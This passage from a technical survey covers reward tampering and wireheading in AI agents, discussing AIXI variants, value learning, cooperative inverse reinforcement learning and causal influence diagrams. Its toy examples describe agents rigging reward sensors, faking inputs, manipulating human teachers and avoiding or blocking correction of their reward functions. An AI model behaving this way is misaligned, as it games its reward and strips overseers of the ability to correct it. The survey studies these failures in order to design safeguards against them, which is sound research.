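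A poor translation could change an agent's behaviour completely. Suppose an agent tries to maximise the total time that people spend happy, and then learns from the theory of relativity that a fast-moving clock runs slow. If it translates "time" as time on Earth's clocks, it has a reason to send happy people travelling at nearly the speed of light, because their happiness will last longer by those clocks. If it uses the people's own clocks and counts only up to a fixed date on Earth, it has a reason to stop them from travelling fast. Its designers had no reason to choose between the two before it learned about relativity.

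Mennen's *u* needs a value for every program, but the proposal lacks a way to assign those values. A good general method of translation would also provide one. De Blanc suggested that programmers could write the utility function for one model they understand, then have a program translate it to every other model before switching the agent on. But de Blanc's best result covers only two corridors, while AIXI considers infinitely many programs.

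### AIXI with any utility over histories

Thirteen years after Anja and Mennen's exchange, Hutter returned to the idea of giving AIXI a different goal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. The paper therefore defines a version of AIXI that maximises a utility function over histories of actions and percepts. The percepts need not include rewards.

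They prove that this agent has a best policy as long as the utility function is continuous, meaning that any two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. This condition rules out a problem that Mennen had also noticed. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*. Pressing it in cycle 10 is worth 0.9 and in cycle 100 is worth 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more cycle, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. No policy is best. The utility function isn't continuous because the history in which the agent never presses the button is worth 0, but it agrees for as long as one likes with histories worth almost 1.

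The new version also lets designers decide how an agent should value its own death, which AIXI's standard formula sets at 0. Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability in AIXI's predictions represents death. It could instead represent ignorance about what comes next, in which case a cautious agent might assume the worst possible continuation.

Whether the missing probability is read as death or as ignorance can change which action an agent chooses. In one of their examples, an action with a reward of 1 is always safe, and an action with a reward of 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first cycle's reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves each cycle after that. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the risky action is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, a "cautious"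 agent assumes the worst possible continuation, which is a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle because this environment has no lower reward. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

Mennen's objection to Anja's proposal still applies, because a history contains only the agent's actions and inputs. The goal seeker that used the delusion box to fake success also had a goal defined over its inputs. An agent that values histories in which its camera shows healthy people has as much reason to fake the pictures as AIXI has to fake its reward.

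However, the objection depends on which function over histories the designers choose. Suppose an agent has opened the casing of its score sensor, and the sensor then reports a win. The programs in which it won the game might have a combined probability of 0.1, and those in which it changed the wiring 0.9. Mennen's agent, which gives 1 to a real win and 0 to a fake, would assign this situation an expected utility of 0.1. Designers could write a utility function over histories that gives 0.1 to this history directly, and 0.99 to one with the same report in which the agent never went near the sensor. An agent that maximised this function would make the same choices as Mennen's.

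Anja proved that this conversion always works, so utilities over histories can express everything that utilities over programs can. Wyeth and Hutter likewise state that their framework covers Mennen's and Hibbard's proposals. But the converted function is harder to compute, because finding the probabilities requires dividing by a quantity that no program can calculate exactly. The conversion also moves the glider problem into the utility function without making it any easier, because designers can't know that the history with the open casing deserves 0.1 unless they already know how to tell a won game from a rewired sensor inside every program.

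With an infinite lifetime, the conversion can also violate the continuity requirement. If a goal depends on a hidden fact and the agent receives noisy evidence about it forever, two histories can be identical for a million cycles and still support opposite answers in the long run. Designers could avoid this by scoring the agent on what the evidence shows at some fixed time.

Wyeth and Hutter have shown that the mathematics of AIXI does not require an agent to value reward. Their theorem applies to a function that measures human welfare in every possible model of the world, provided the function is continuous, and it also applies to a function that counts blue pixels. Since nobody knows how to write the welfare function by hand, some researchers have proposed that the agent learn it from people.

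## Can an agent learn its values from people without wanting the reward itself?

People can only tell an agent about their values through some input, such as a keyboard, a camera or a reward button. AIXI maximises one part of that input, the reward. A value learner is instead uncertain what it should value, and treats the input as evidence. It should then have no reason to send itself false praise, just as a doctor treating a fever has no reason to cool the thermometer. Several researchers have tried to turn this idea into a precise design. The hard part has been preventing the agent from choosing what it will learn.

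### Approval as evidence

Yudkowsky described an early version in *Creating Friendly AI* and introduced it with four comic dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first dialogue, it rejects his correction because a corrected AI would make fewer copies. In the second, its higher goal is for him to be satisfied with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain until he is. In the third, it accepts the correction but has already turned the Midwest into copies of him. In the fourth, it considers that it may have misunderstood and checks with him before acting.

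Yudkowsky called the approach behind the last dialogue external reference semantics. The AI tries to achieve something outside itself, labelled "Friendliness", and treats its current description of Friendliness as only a hypothesis about that thing. He compared this with two simpler designs. An AI that tries to achieve whatever its concept of Friendliness contains can swap the contents for something easier, which is wireheading. An AI that tries to achieve a fixed list of contents won't do that, but it will resist its programmers. If it has three goals and they want to delete one, it predicts that the edited AI would pursue only two, so it blocks the edit. An AI that regards its list as an approximation gains nothing by swapping the contents, and it has a reason to let people improve the list.

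The programmers' statements then count as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts 90% confident that some action is Friendly. It believes that the programmers would type "X is Friendly" 80% of the time if that were true and 1% of the time if it were false. If they type the message, its confidence rises to 99.86%. If they type nothing, its confidence rises from 90% to 95.24%, because they are more likely to comment on something bad.

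Now suppose that the AI types the message itself. The words would appear whether or not the action is Friendly, so they give the AI no evidence either way, and its confidence stays at 90%. If the forgery also blocked the real answer, the AI would lose its chance to find out. A reward maximiser, by contrast, would achieve its goal by forging a reward.

Learning values from what people say works only if the AI keeps track of what caused each message. Yudkowsky warned that attaching adjustable "probabilities" to a set of goals is not enough. If a signal always raises the weight of a goal, whatever caused the signal, the signal is the AI's real goal and the AI can produce it itself. Defining Friendliness as whatever the programmers say has the same flaw.

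Treating people as evidence also gives the AI possible grounds to stop listening to them. A young AI believes that its programmers are reliable mainly because they told it so. If it later learns enough about human nature to see a 0.2% chance that they have vastly overstated their confidence in everything, their word alone can never make it more than 99.8% sure of anything. Yudkowsky thought that if the AI caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, nearly everything they had taught it could become invalid. The lie wouldn't matter to a reward maximiser as long as it kept receiving rewards.

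### A probability for every utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, wrote the idea as a formula much like AIXI's. In simplified form, his value learner scores a plan *a* as

$$V(a) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here *h* is a complete history of actions and percepts, and *P*(*h* | *a*) is the probability that the plan leads to it. The inner sum runs over many candidate utility functions *U*. It weights the score each one gives the history by *P*(*U* | *h*), the probability that *U* is the right one given that history.

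Suppose a gardening robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want roses or vegetables, and that planting the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Planting roses without asking is worth 0.5. If the robot asks first, and the owner's answer is right 90% of the time, the plan is worth 0.9. The robot will therefore ask without being told to, as long as asking takes less than 0.4 off that value.

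It also can't plan to hear a particular answer. The answer will move its probability for roses to 90% or 10%, but it expects each half the time, so the average is still 50%. According to the LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading*, Dewey noted that an agent with well-behaved probabilities cannot deliberately make one of the utility functions more probable. The post suggests this may not help unless people understand and trust the whole formula the agent uses to judge the final history. A designer who starts with one utility function and adds rules for changing it in response to observations could end up with something that resembles wireheading.

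### Is a value learner a reward maximiser under another name?

Tyler (2011) recommended Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* in a newsgroup thread of the same name, and another subscriber, Curt Welch, objected. Welch argued that any value learner people build must contain two machines, a hardware calculator that works out the expected value of its options and a second machine that picks actions to maximise the result. He reasoned that because the calculator is a physical object, a sufficiently intelligent agent will see that it could modify the calculator. Welch concluded that every value learner is a reward maximiser and that the wirehead problem is "always on the table".

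The objection also has a mathematical form. If we define *R*(*h*) as the inner sum in Dewey's formula, his agent maximises the expected value of *R*, so it is formally a reward maximiser.

But "maximise the result of the calculation" can describe two different machines. Suppose the gardening robot can either ask its owner and plant accordingly, or rewire its calculator to output 1 forever and plant nothing. One kind of robot, like Hibbard's agent, scores each predicted future with its current calculator, so it rejects the one with no roses or vegetables. Another kind predicts what number the calculator will show later and chooses the plan with the highest number, so it rewires the calculator. Dewey's formula describes the first kind, because the agent works out the score *R* while planning and doesn't wait to receive it. Describing the agent as maximising the result of a calculation therefore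 doesn't give it a reward channel, although careless engineers could.

Tyler took a position in between. He thought systems like Dewey's would probably wirehead unless their designers took special care. But he saw some advantage in putting the scoring inside the agent, since the designers can then build in the goal instead of having the agent work it out from a reward signal.

The redescription does expose another weakness. *R*(*h*) is an observation-based utility, because the history *h* contains only actions and percepts. Suppose vegetables always thrive in the garden, roses thrive half the time, and the owner's answers are always right. Asking and obeying is then worth 0.75 on average. If a forged request for vegetables changes *P*(*U* | *h*) as much as a real one, forging it is worth 1. Welch ran into the same problem with his proposal to implant sensors in people's brains and have robots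 maximise the combined reward signal. He conceded that the robots could block the signals or fake them.

So the safety of Dewey's agent depends on *P*(*U* | *h*), and his formula leaves the designers to supply it.

### When the reward is the evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out a version in which the evidence about values is an ordinary reward signal. They wanted an agent as easy to train as a reinforcement learner but with no motive to tamper with that signal.

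In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state *s* that includes the outside world and the condition of the agent's sensors. A person or program called the principal looks at the state and gives it an inner reward *ř* = *u*\*(*s*), where *u*\* is the true utility function. The agent sees only the observed reward *r* = *d*(*ř*), where *d* represents whatever the agent has done to its reward sensor, much like the program in a delusion box. If the agent hasn't altered the sensor, the two rewards are equal.

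The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* covers what will happen. *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of observing reward *r* in that state. *C* covers what is valuable. It starts with a probability *C*(*u*) for each candidate utility function *u*, and *C*(*r* | *s*) is the total probability of the candidates that give state *s* the value *r*. When the agent observes reward *r* in state *s*, it drops every candidate that gives *s* a different value and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which yields *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*). This means the agent treats the observed reward as the inner reward, which is a mistake if the agent has rigged the sensor.

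The value of an action is the expected utility of the resulting state, judged by what the agent will believe after the reward arrives:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

On its own, this leaves the agent making the same choices as one that wants the reward itself, even though the designers meant the reward only as evidence. Every candidate that remains after a reward of *r* gives the state the value *r*, so the average over those candidates is also *r*. The formula then simplifies to the sum of *B*(*s* | *a*) *B*(*r* | *s*) *r*, which is the expected reward. In this case, Welch's redescription is exactly right, and it does restore the channel.

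Suppose a robot decorator is about to paint a room blue. Its owner either loves blue and dislikes yellow or the reverse, and the robot assigns equal probability to each. The robot can leave its reward sensor alone or rig it to report a reward of 1.

| | Value if the owner loves blue | Value if the owner loves yellow | Chance of observing a reward of 1, by *B* | Chance that the room deserves a 1, by *C* | Value to the unconstrained agent |
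|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor left alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensor rigged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The unconstrained agent rigs the sensor, which guarantees that it observes a reward of 1. Under its formula, this reward is proof that the owner loves blue. The room and the chance that the owner will like it are the same in both rows.

### The consistency rule

Everitt and Hutter's remedy restricts the actions the agent may consider. An action is allowed only if *B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*) for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. The agent's forecast of its reward must therefore match its uncertainty about what is valuable. The decorator can leave its sensor alone, because *B* and *C* both give a reward of 1 a probability of 0.5. It cannot rig the sensor, because *B* would then give that reward a probability of 1, while *C* would give it 0.5.

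The designers only need to be able to ask the agent for the two probabilities. They don't have to list the forbidden kinds of tampering or find the sensor inside the agent's model of the world.

The theorem is that an agent restricted in this way has no incentive to wirehead. Its proof takes one line. For any state that an allowed action might lead to, the agent's average belief in a utility function after the reward is

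$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = C(u) \sum_r \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\, C(r \mid s, u) = C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s, u) = C(u)$$

The first step is Bayes' rule. In the second, *B*(*r* | *s*) and *C*(*r* | *s*) cancel because the rule makes them equal. The last sum is 1 because each utility function gives a state exactly one value. Putting the result back into the formula for *V*(*a*) leaves

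$$V(a) = \sum_{s,\,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation. The agent now ranks its allowed actions as if it had a fixed utility function based on the world, equal to the average of all the candidate utility functions weighted by their current probabilities.

The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare its situation to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Rigging the sensor is like looking in the fridge with a picture of milk held in front of one's eyes. Their principle is closely related to one Armstrong (2015) proposed in *Motivated Value Selection*, which studied when an agent's present values give it a reason to interfere with how it acquires new ones.

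Without the rule, an agent programmed with the last formula would learn nothing about values if *C* never changed. If *C* changed after each reward, the agent's goal would change at each step, so today's agent would have a reason to stop tomorrow's from learning, and might even remove its own ability to learn. The restricted agent avoids this conflict because it judges actions by what it will believe later.

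Everitt and Hutter also show that an unrestricted agent may act against its own best guess about what people want. Their chess player assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as +1. Both score a neutral position as 0. The unrestricted player loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1. A reward of 1 for a lost game fits only the second utility function, so the player values this plan at 1. The restricted player uses its present beliefs, as in the last formula, to value losing at −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

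Some tampering passes the test. If the decorator's sensor swapped 0 and 1, a reward of 1 would still have a probability of 0.5, so the rule would permit the swap and the robot would learn exactly the wrong colour. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could delude itself with an allowed action. They assume it won't do so without a reason, since tampering usually takes deliberate effort and the theorem shows that it brings no gain. The theorem also doesn't prevent accidents or tampering by other people.

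The toy problem used to test the design had 20 states, combining five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could work normally, reverse the sign of the reward, always report −3 or always report 3, the maximum. There were ten candidate utility functions, and each agent could move directly to any state. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent was allowed to choose only states with a working sensor. Even states with the sign reversed were usually disallowed, because the agent did not consider the candidate utility functions equally likely. The experiment confirms the algebra, but the agents started with a correct model of every way to tamper, and the restricted one also started with information about which states were clean.

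### Where would C come from?

The theorem requires *C* to agree with *B* whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter sketched two approaches to guaranteeing this but left the problem open.

One way is to start from *B* and use a few states in which the designers are sure that the sensor works. Suppose the decorator's owner might love only blue, love only yellow, or be happy with either. With a working sensor, *B* gives a reward of 1 a probability of 0.7 in a blue room and 0.5 in a yellow one. The 0.7 is the combined probability of "blue" and "either", and the 0.5 is that of "yellow" and "either". The probabilities of the three possibilities must add up to 1, so "either" has 0.2, "blue" 0.5 and "yellow" 0.3. These values can't be worked out from one room alone. In the experiment, which had ten candidates and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough.

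This makes the agent's values depend on the designers' judgment that those states are clean. If the sensor had been stuck at 1 in the yellow room, the same calculation would give "either" 0.7, "yellow" 0.3 and "blue" 0. The consistency rule would then require the robot to keep these mistaken beliefs.

The other approach is to start from *C* and derive *B*. This requires the designers to tell the agent how each state of its sensor turns an inner reward into an observed one. Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most cases. If designers could do it, they could have the agent maximise the inner reward and wouldn't need the rule.

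Human values are a much harder case than paint, because nobody has a short list of candidates that is sure to include the right one. Some candidates might also assign value to a rigged sensor for its own sake, and the theorem does not address those. Everitt and Hutter did not know whether an approximate match between *B* and *C* would be enough, or how to extend the result from one action to a sequence.

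They also listed three problems from Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* that they had not shown their agent could avoid. The first is that an agent may generalise from its evidence in a way nobody foresaw. The second is how to find the things people care about in the agent's model of the world, which is the glider problem again. The third is corrigibility, or whether the agent lets people correct it.

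### Learning from what people do

People reveal their values through their actions as well as the rewards they give. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually on the assumption that they are pursuing it efficiently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with using this method directly. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might conclude that coffee is valuable and want some for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't teach the robot very well, because they never show it where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot gets too hot.

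Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. Since the robot's payoff depends on what the human actually values, the robot has a reason to learn θ, and the human has a reason to teach it.

In the paper's example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. But a robot that expects people to ignore it would infer only that θ is below 0.5. If it started with all values equally likely, its average estimate would be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each,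 the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated humans who steered a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot inferred the reward better from demonstrations meant to teach than from demonstrations meant to maximize reward. The best solution to the game assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality". In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve the game and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally.

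Behaviour shows only part of what people value, however well the human teaches. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses the term "value generalization problem" for the problem of predicting the rest. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some of them from others. If he is right, an AI could infer values nobody has demonstrated, but this leaves open whether the agent might interfere with the demonstrations.

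In the game, the robot has no reward signal to fake, and nothing it does can change θ. It can still affect what the human does. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the robot watches and responds as well as it can, it expects a payoff of about 67. Now suppose the robot can hide the wire for paperclips, so that the human has to make two staples. A robot that reads every action as a free choice would conclude that θ is below 1/3 and expect 75 from making 90 staples, so it hides the wire. Those staples are worth only 45 on average. A robot that takes its own interference into account learns nothing about θ from staples the human was forced to make. It expects only 50 after hiding the wire, so it leaves the wire alone.

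Everitt and Hutter warn that inverse reinforcement learning is open to this kind of manipulation, at least in its simplest forms. As with the AI that typed its own approval, the robot's safety depends on whether it accounts for what caused the evidence.

### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave a general account of when an agent can steer what it learns. In their main example, a child chooses one parent to ask whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 by the banker's standard, and being a doctor earns a reward of 1 by the doctor's.

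| What the child believes about its parents | Can the child steer the answer? | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | No | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either career, whatever the other says | Not on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes | Riggable |

In the uninfluenceable case, a fact about the world determines which career is right, and asking only reveals that fact. In the riggable case, the child chooses its own values by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother and learns nothing.

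An agent in a riggable process may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her, because it expects a reward of 9 from asking her and 1 from asking its father. Yet by either of the two standards, it would have been better off by 1 if it had asked its father. Armstrong and colleagues also cite a program that asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly, which gives the program a reason to tell the user the password.

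An agent that cannot shift the average can still manipulate the process to get an easier goal. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals but not the sides. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up with the goal that White wins, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because its goal is then to lose the game, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

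Everitt and Hutter left open whether they could relax their consistency rule so that it held on average over the states an action might lead to, rather than in every one of them. The chess example suggests that the relaxed rule could let an agent reverse what it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a "counterfactual" method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. It ties the agent's values to what the agent would have learned by following some fixed policy, whatever it actually does. The child could commit to the career its mother would have named if asked today. Asking its father, or bribing its mother tomorrow, would then make no difference. But someone has to choose the fixed policy. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, whoever decides which parent the policy asks also decides the child's career.

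## Can a reward signal be kept and tampering made unattractive?

Designers who want to keep a reward signal could try to lock it away, as Lenat did when he put part of Eurisko's code beyond the reach of its heuristics. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They look instead for designs in which the agent would gain nothing by tampering, however capable it became.

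### Drawing the reward process

They use causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else, such as the state of the world or the code that computes the reward. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

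An agent can gain by influencing something only if the diagram has a path of arrows, solid or dotted, from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Without such a path, the agent has no reason to tamper with it, no matter how intelligent the agent is. Even with a path, the agent may have no reason to tamper. If a reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, for instance, the agent gains nothing by changing it.

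The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its designers want diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. Two tiles are switches, one setting the reward for each diamond in the goal area and the other the reward for each rock. Stepping on a switch flips it between +1 and −1. When the agent walks over a third tile, where the user stands, the user sets both switches correctly, to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Both switches start at the wrong value, so the agent initially earns reward for rocks.

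This agent could tamper with three things:

- **The reward function**, by stepping on the switches.
- **The feedback that trains the function**, by walking around the user, who then never corrects the mistake.
- **The function's inputs**, in a second version of the grid where the reward depends on what the agent sees. There it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

Suppose the first grid has one diamond and two rocks. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both switches to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area, which earns it 3 per time step. With the switches set correctly, it could earn at most 1. In the diagram, a path leads from the agent's action to the switches and on to its later rewards.

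### Judging the future by today's reward function

The main fix cuts the direct link from later settings of the switches to the rewards the agent plans for. An agent planning at time *k* predicts the states that will follow and scores all of them with the reward function in force at time *k*, even if a different one will be in force by the time they arrive. With *S* for the state and Θ for the setting of the reward function, the two ways of scoring are:

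$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Hibbard's agent avoided rewriting its utility function in the same way, but here people may want to change the agent's reward function later. The table gives the score per time step for three plans at the start of the example, when the switches are still set to favour rocks.

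| Plan | Scored by the function in force later | Scored by the function in force now |
|---|---|---|
| Set both switches to +1 and push everything in | 3 | 1 |
| Leave the switches, avoid the user and push the rocks in | 2 | 2 |
| Let the user correct the switches, then push the diamond in | 1 | −1 |

The agent no longer gains by flipping the switch, because the diamond counts against it under today's function. But letting the user correct the switches now has the lowest score of the three options. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later actions will walk around the user and gather rocks. The paper calls such an agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, or working towards one goal now and a conflicting one later. This agent has a reason to keep its reward function as it is, which protects the function from accidental changes but also from changes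 its designers want to make.

A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would follow its current reward function forever, whatever happens to the switches. It scores a route over the user's tile at 2, because it assumes it will still push the rocks in afterwards. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user or step on the switches. In the paper's grid, the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the switches, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on.

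That good result depends partly on where the user stands. This agent neither avoids nor seeks correction, so it would gather rocks if the user stood well off its route. It can also waste a lot of work by pushing rocks into the goal area for several steps, then pushing them out again after the correction to make room for diamonds. An agent that anticipated the correction could avoid this waste, but it would also have a motive to prevent the correction.

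Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that values a situation by the best action available in it, may naturally ignore future changes to that function. Some variants of SARSA, another standard algorithm, which uses the action the agent goes on to take, may naturally consider them.

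Both designs require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The function must also score states of the world rather than its own future settings. For the TI-considering agent, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

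### Learning from feedback without steering it

Having an agent ignore future corrections is a crude way to keep it correctable, because it can't prepare for what it is about to learn. Two other designs let the agent plan for corrections by giving it a target that its actions can't change.

In direct learning, the agent's target is the reward function the user intends, and it treats the user's feedback as evidence about that function, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game. If the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible. Under conditions like those above, its only possible reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

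The agent never observes the intended function, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to that function, and the designers have to specify the relation. They might assume that users act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this assumption doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. If the designers get the relation wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction that it should have accepted.

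In the other design, Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual method, the agent pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. In the grid, that policy could be to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would then have set the switches to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The designers don't have to specify how feedback relates to the intended function, but the agent must be able to learn the process by which users update the reward function, and that process must work the same way in the imagined case as in the real one.

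The counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction. Suppose a user changes the reward function after watching the agent break a vase. If the safe policy would not have broken the vase, the user would not have made that change under that policy, so the agent has no reason to adopt it.

Both designs leave the agent with a motive to get information, which it could get by interrogating the user forcefully. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest having the agent learn in one of these two ways but ignore possible changes to the learning process itself. If the learning went wrong, people could replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

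### Faked inputs

An agent that scores the future with its current reward function can still fake that function's inputs, which is why Ring and Orseau expected even a Gödel machine to use the delusion box.

In the second version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. An ordinary reward maximiser covers all four tiles with fake diamonds and then visits the goal area.

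One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, which includes the steps the agent took to add the fakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can be written to reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent for moving one step up, one step right and then standing still. They concede that this isn't practical, since designers who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly.

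The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. But the reward function has to read those beliefs, and the agent may encode them differently as it learns. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour under the second.

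As with the reward function, an agent that plans for changes to its model may have a reason to prevent them, while one that ignores them has no reason to interfere. Majha and colleagues left open whether a robot rewarded for its beliefs would edit them. An agent of the second kind would have no reason to, provided its model is private and its reward function is fixed. It scores the future by the beliefs its present model would form, so it gains nothing by changing how it will form beliefs later.

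Designers would still have to identify which part of the agent's beliefs represents diamonds, which is the glider problem again. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. All these designs remove only the motive to tamper, so an agent whose reward function favours the wrong thing will still pursue it.

### When some rewards are false

Rewards can also be wrong without the agent planning to falsify them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask how well an agent can do when some of its rewards are false, whatever the cause. They give the example of a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

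In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. In the kitchen, the function might leave the reward unchanged, while in the shower it turns every reward into 1. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the truth from the start.

If nothing limits how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can do well in every possible world. Each world has a mirror world in which a true reward of *x* becomes 1 − *x* and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. Suppose baking cakes is truly worth 1 and showering 0, but the robot observes 1 for both. In the mirror world, baking is worth 0 and showering 1, and the robot still observes 1 for both. A policy that averages a true reward of 0.8 in one world averages 0.2 in the other. The worst-case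 regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Assuming that only a few states are corrupt doesn't help enough, even if the agent is designed to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. Once it has visited every state, it settles on the one with the highest observed reward. But the observed rewards could be the same in a world with only two corrupt states, where the chosen state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent's worst-case average regret is 0.99 per step, the same as for an ordinary reward maximiser. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learner can avoid this problem because it starts with information about which states are not corrupt.

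The problem arises because an ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it can never check the shower's reward from anywhere else. The 2017 paper calls feedback "decoupled" if the agent can learn in one state about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the reward for showering. The table shows how this helps if the robot knows that at most one of the two rooms gives false reports.

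| Feedback | Learned in the kitchen | Learned in the shower | True rewards still possible (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kitchen is worth 0 | Shower is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean the reports from both rooms are false. If the two reports disagreed, the robot couldn't tell which to believe, but with a report from a third room it could go with the majority. In general, if at most *q* states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states. If this is true of every state, the agent's average regret falls to zero over time.

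A supervisor's careful evaluations in a safe laboratory can meet this condition, and so can stories, which can describe almost any situation. Watching people act is a borderline case, because their actions mainly reveal the value of situations they can soon reach. Everitt and colleagues constructed an example in which a robot that learns by watching misperceives a person's actions in one state, concludes that the person wants to be in that state, and stays there permanently.

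If designers can't provide such feedback, they can limit the damage with a quantiliser, an agent that chooses at random among the options whose observed reward is above some threshold. Its average regret is at most about 0.06 if no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state. In small grid worlds with one corrupt tile, an ordinary learner got an average true reward of about 0.01. Quantilisers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 with four good tiles, depending on the threshold, but only between 0.05 and 0.38 with one good tile, because a random choice helps little when good options are as rare as bad ones.

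These results assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption in each state never changes. An agent that built itself a delusion box could violate both assumptions, and the paper does not resolve that case.

### A sealed room and a short horizon

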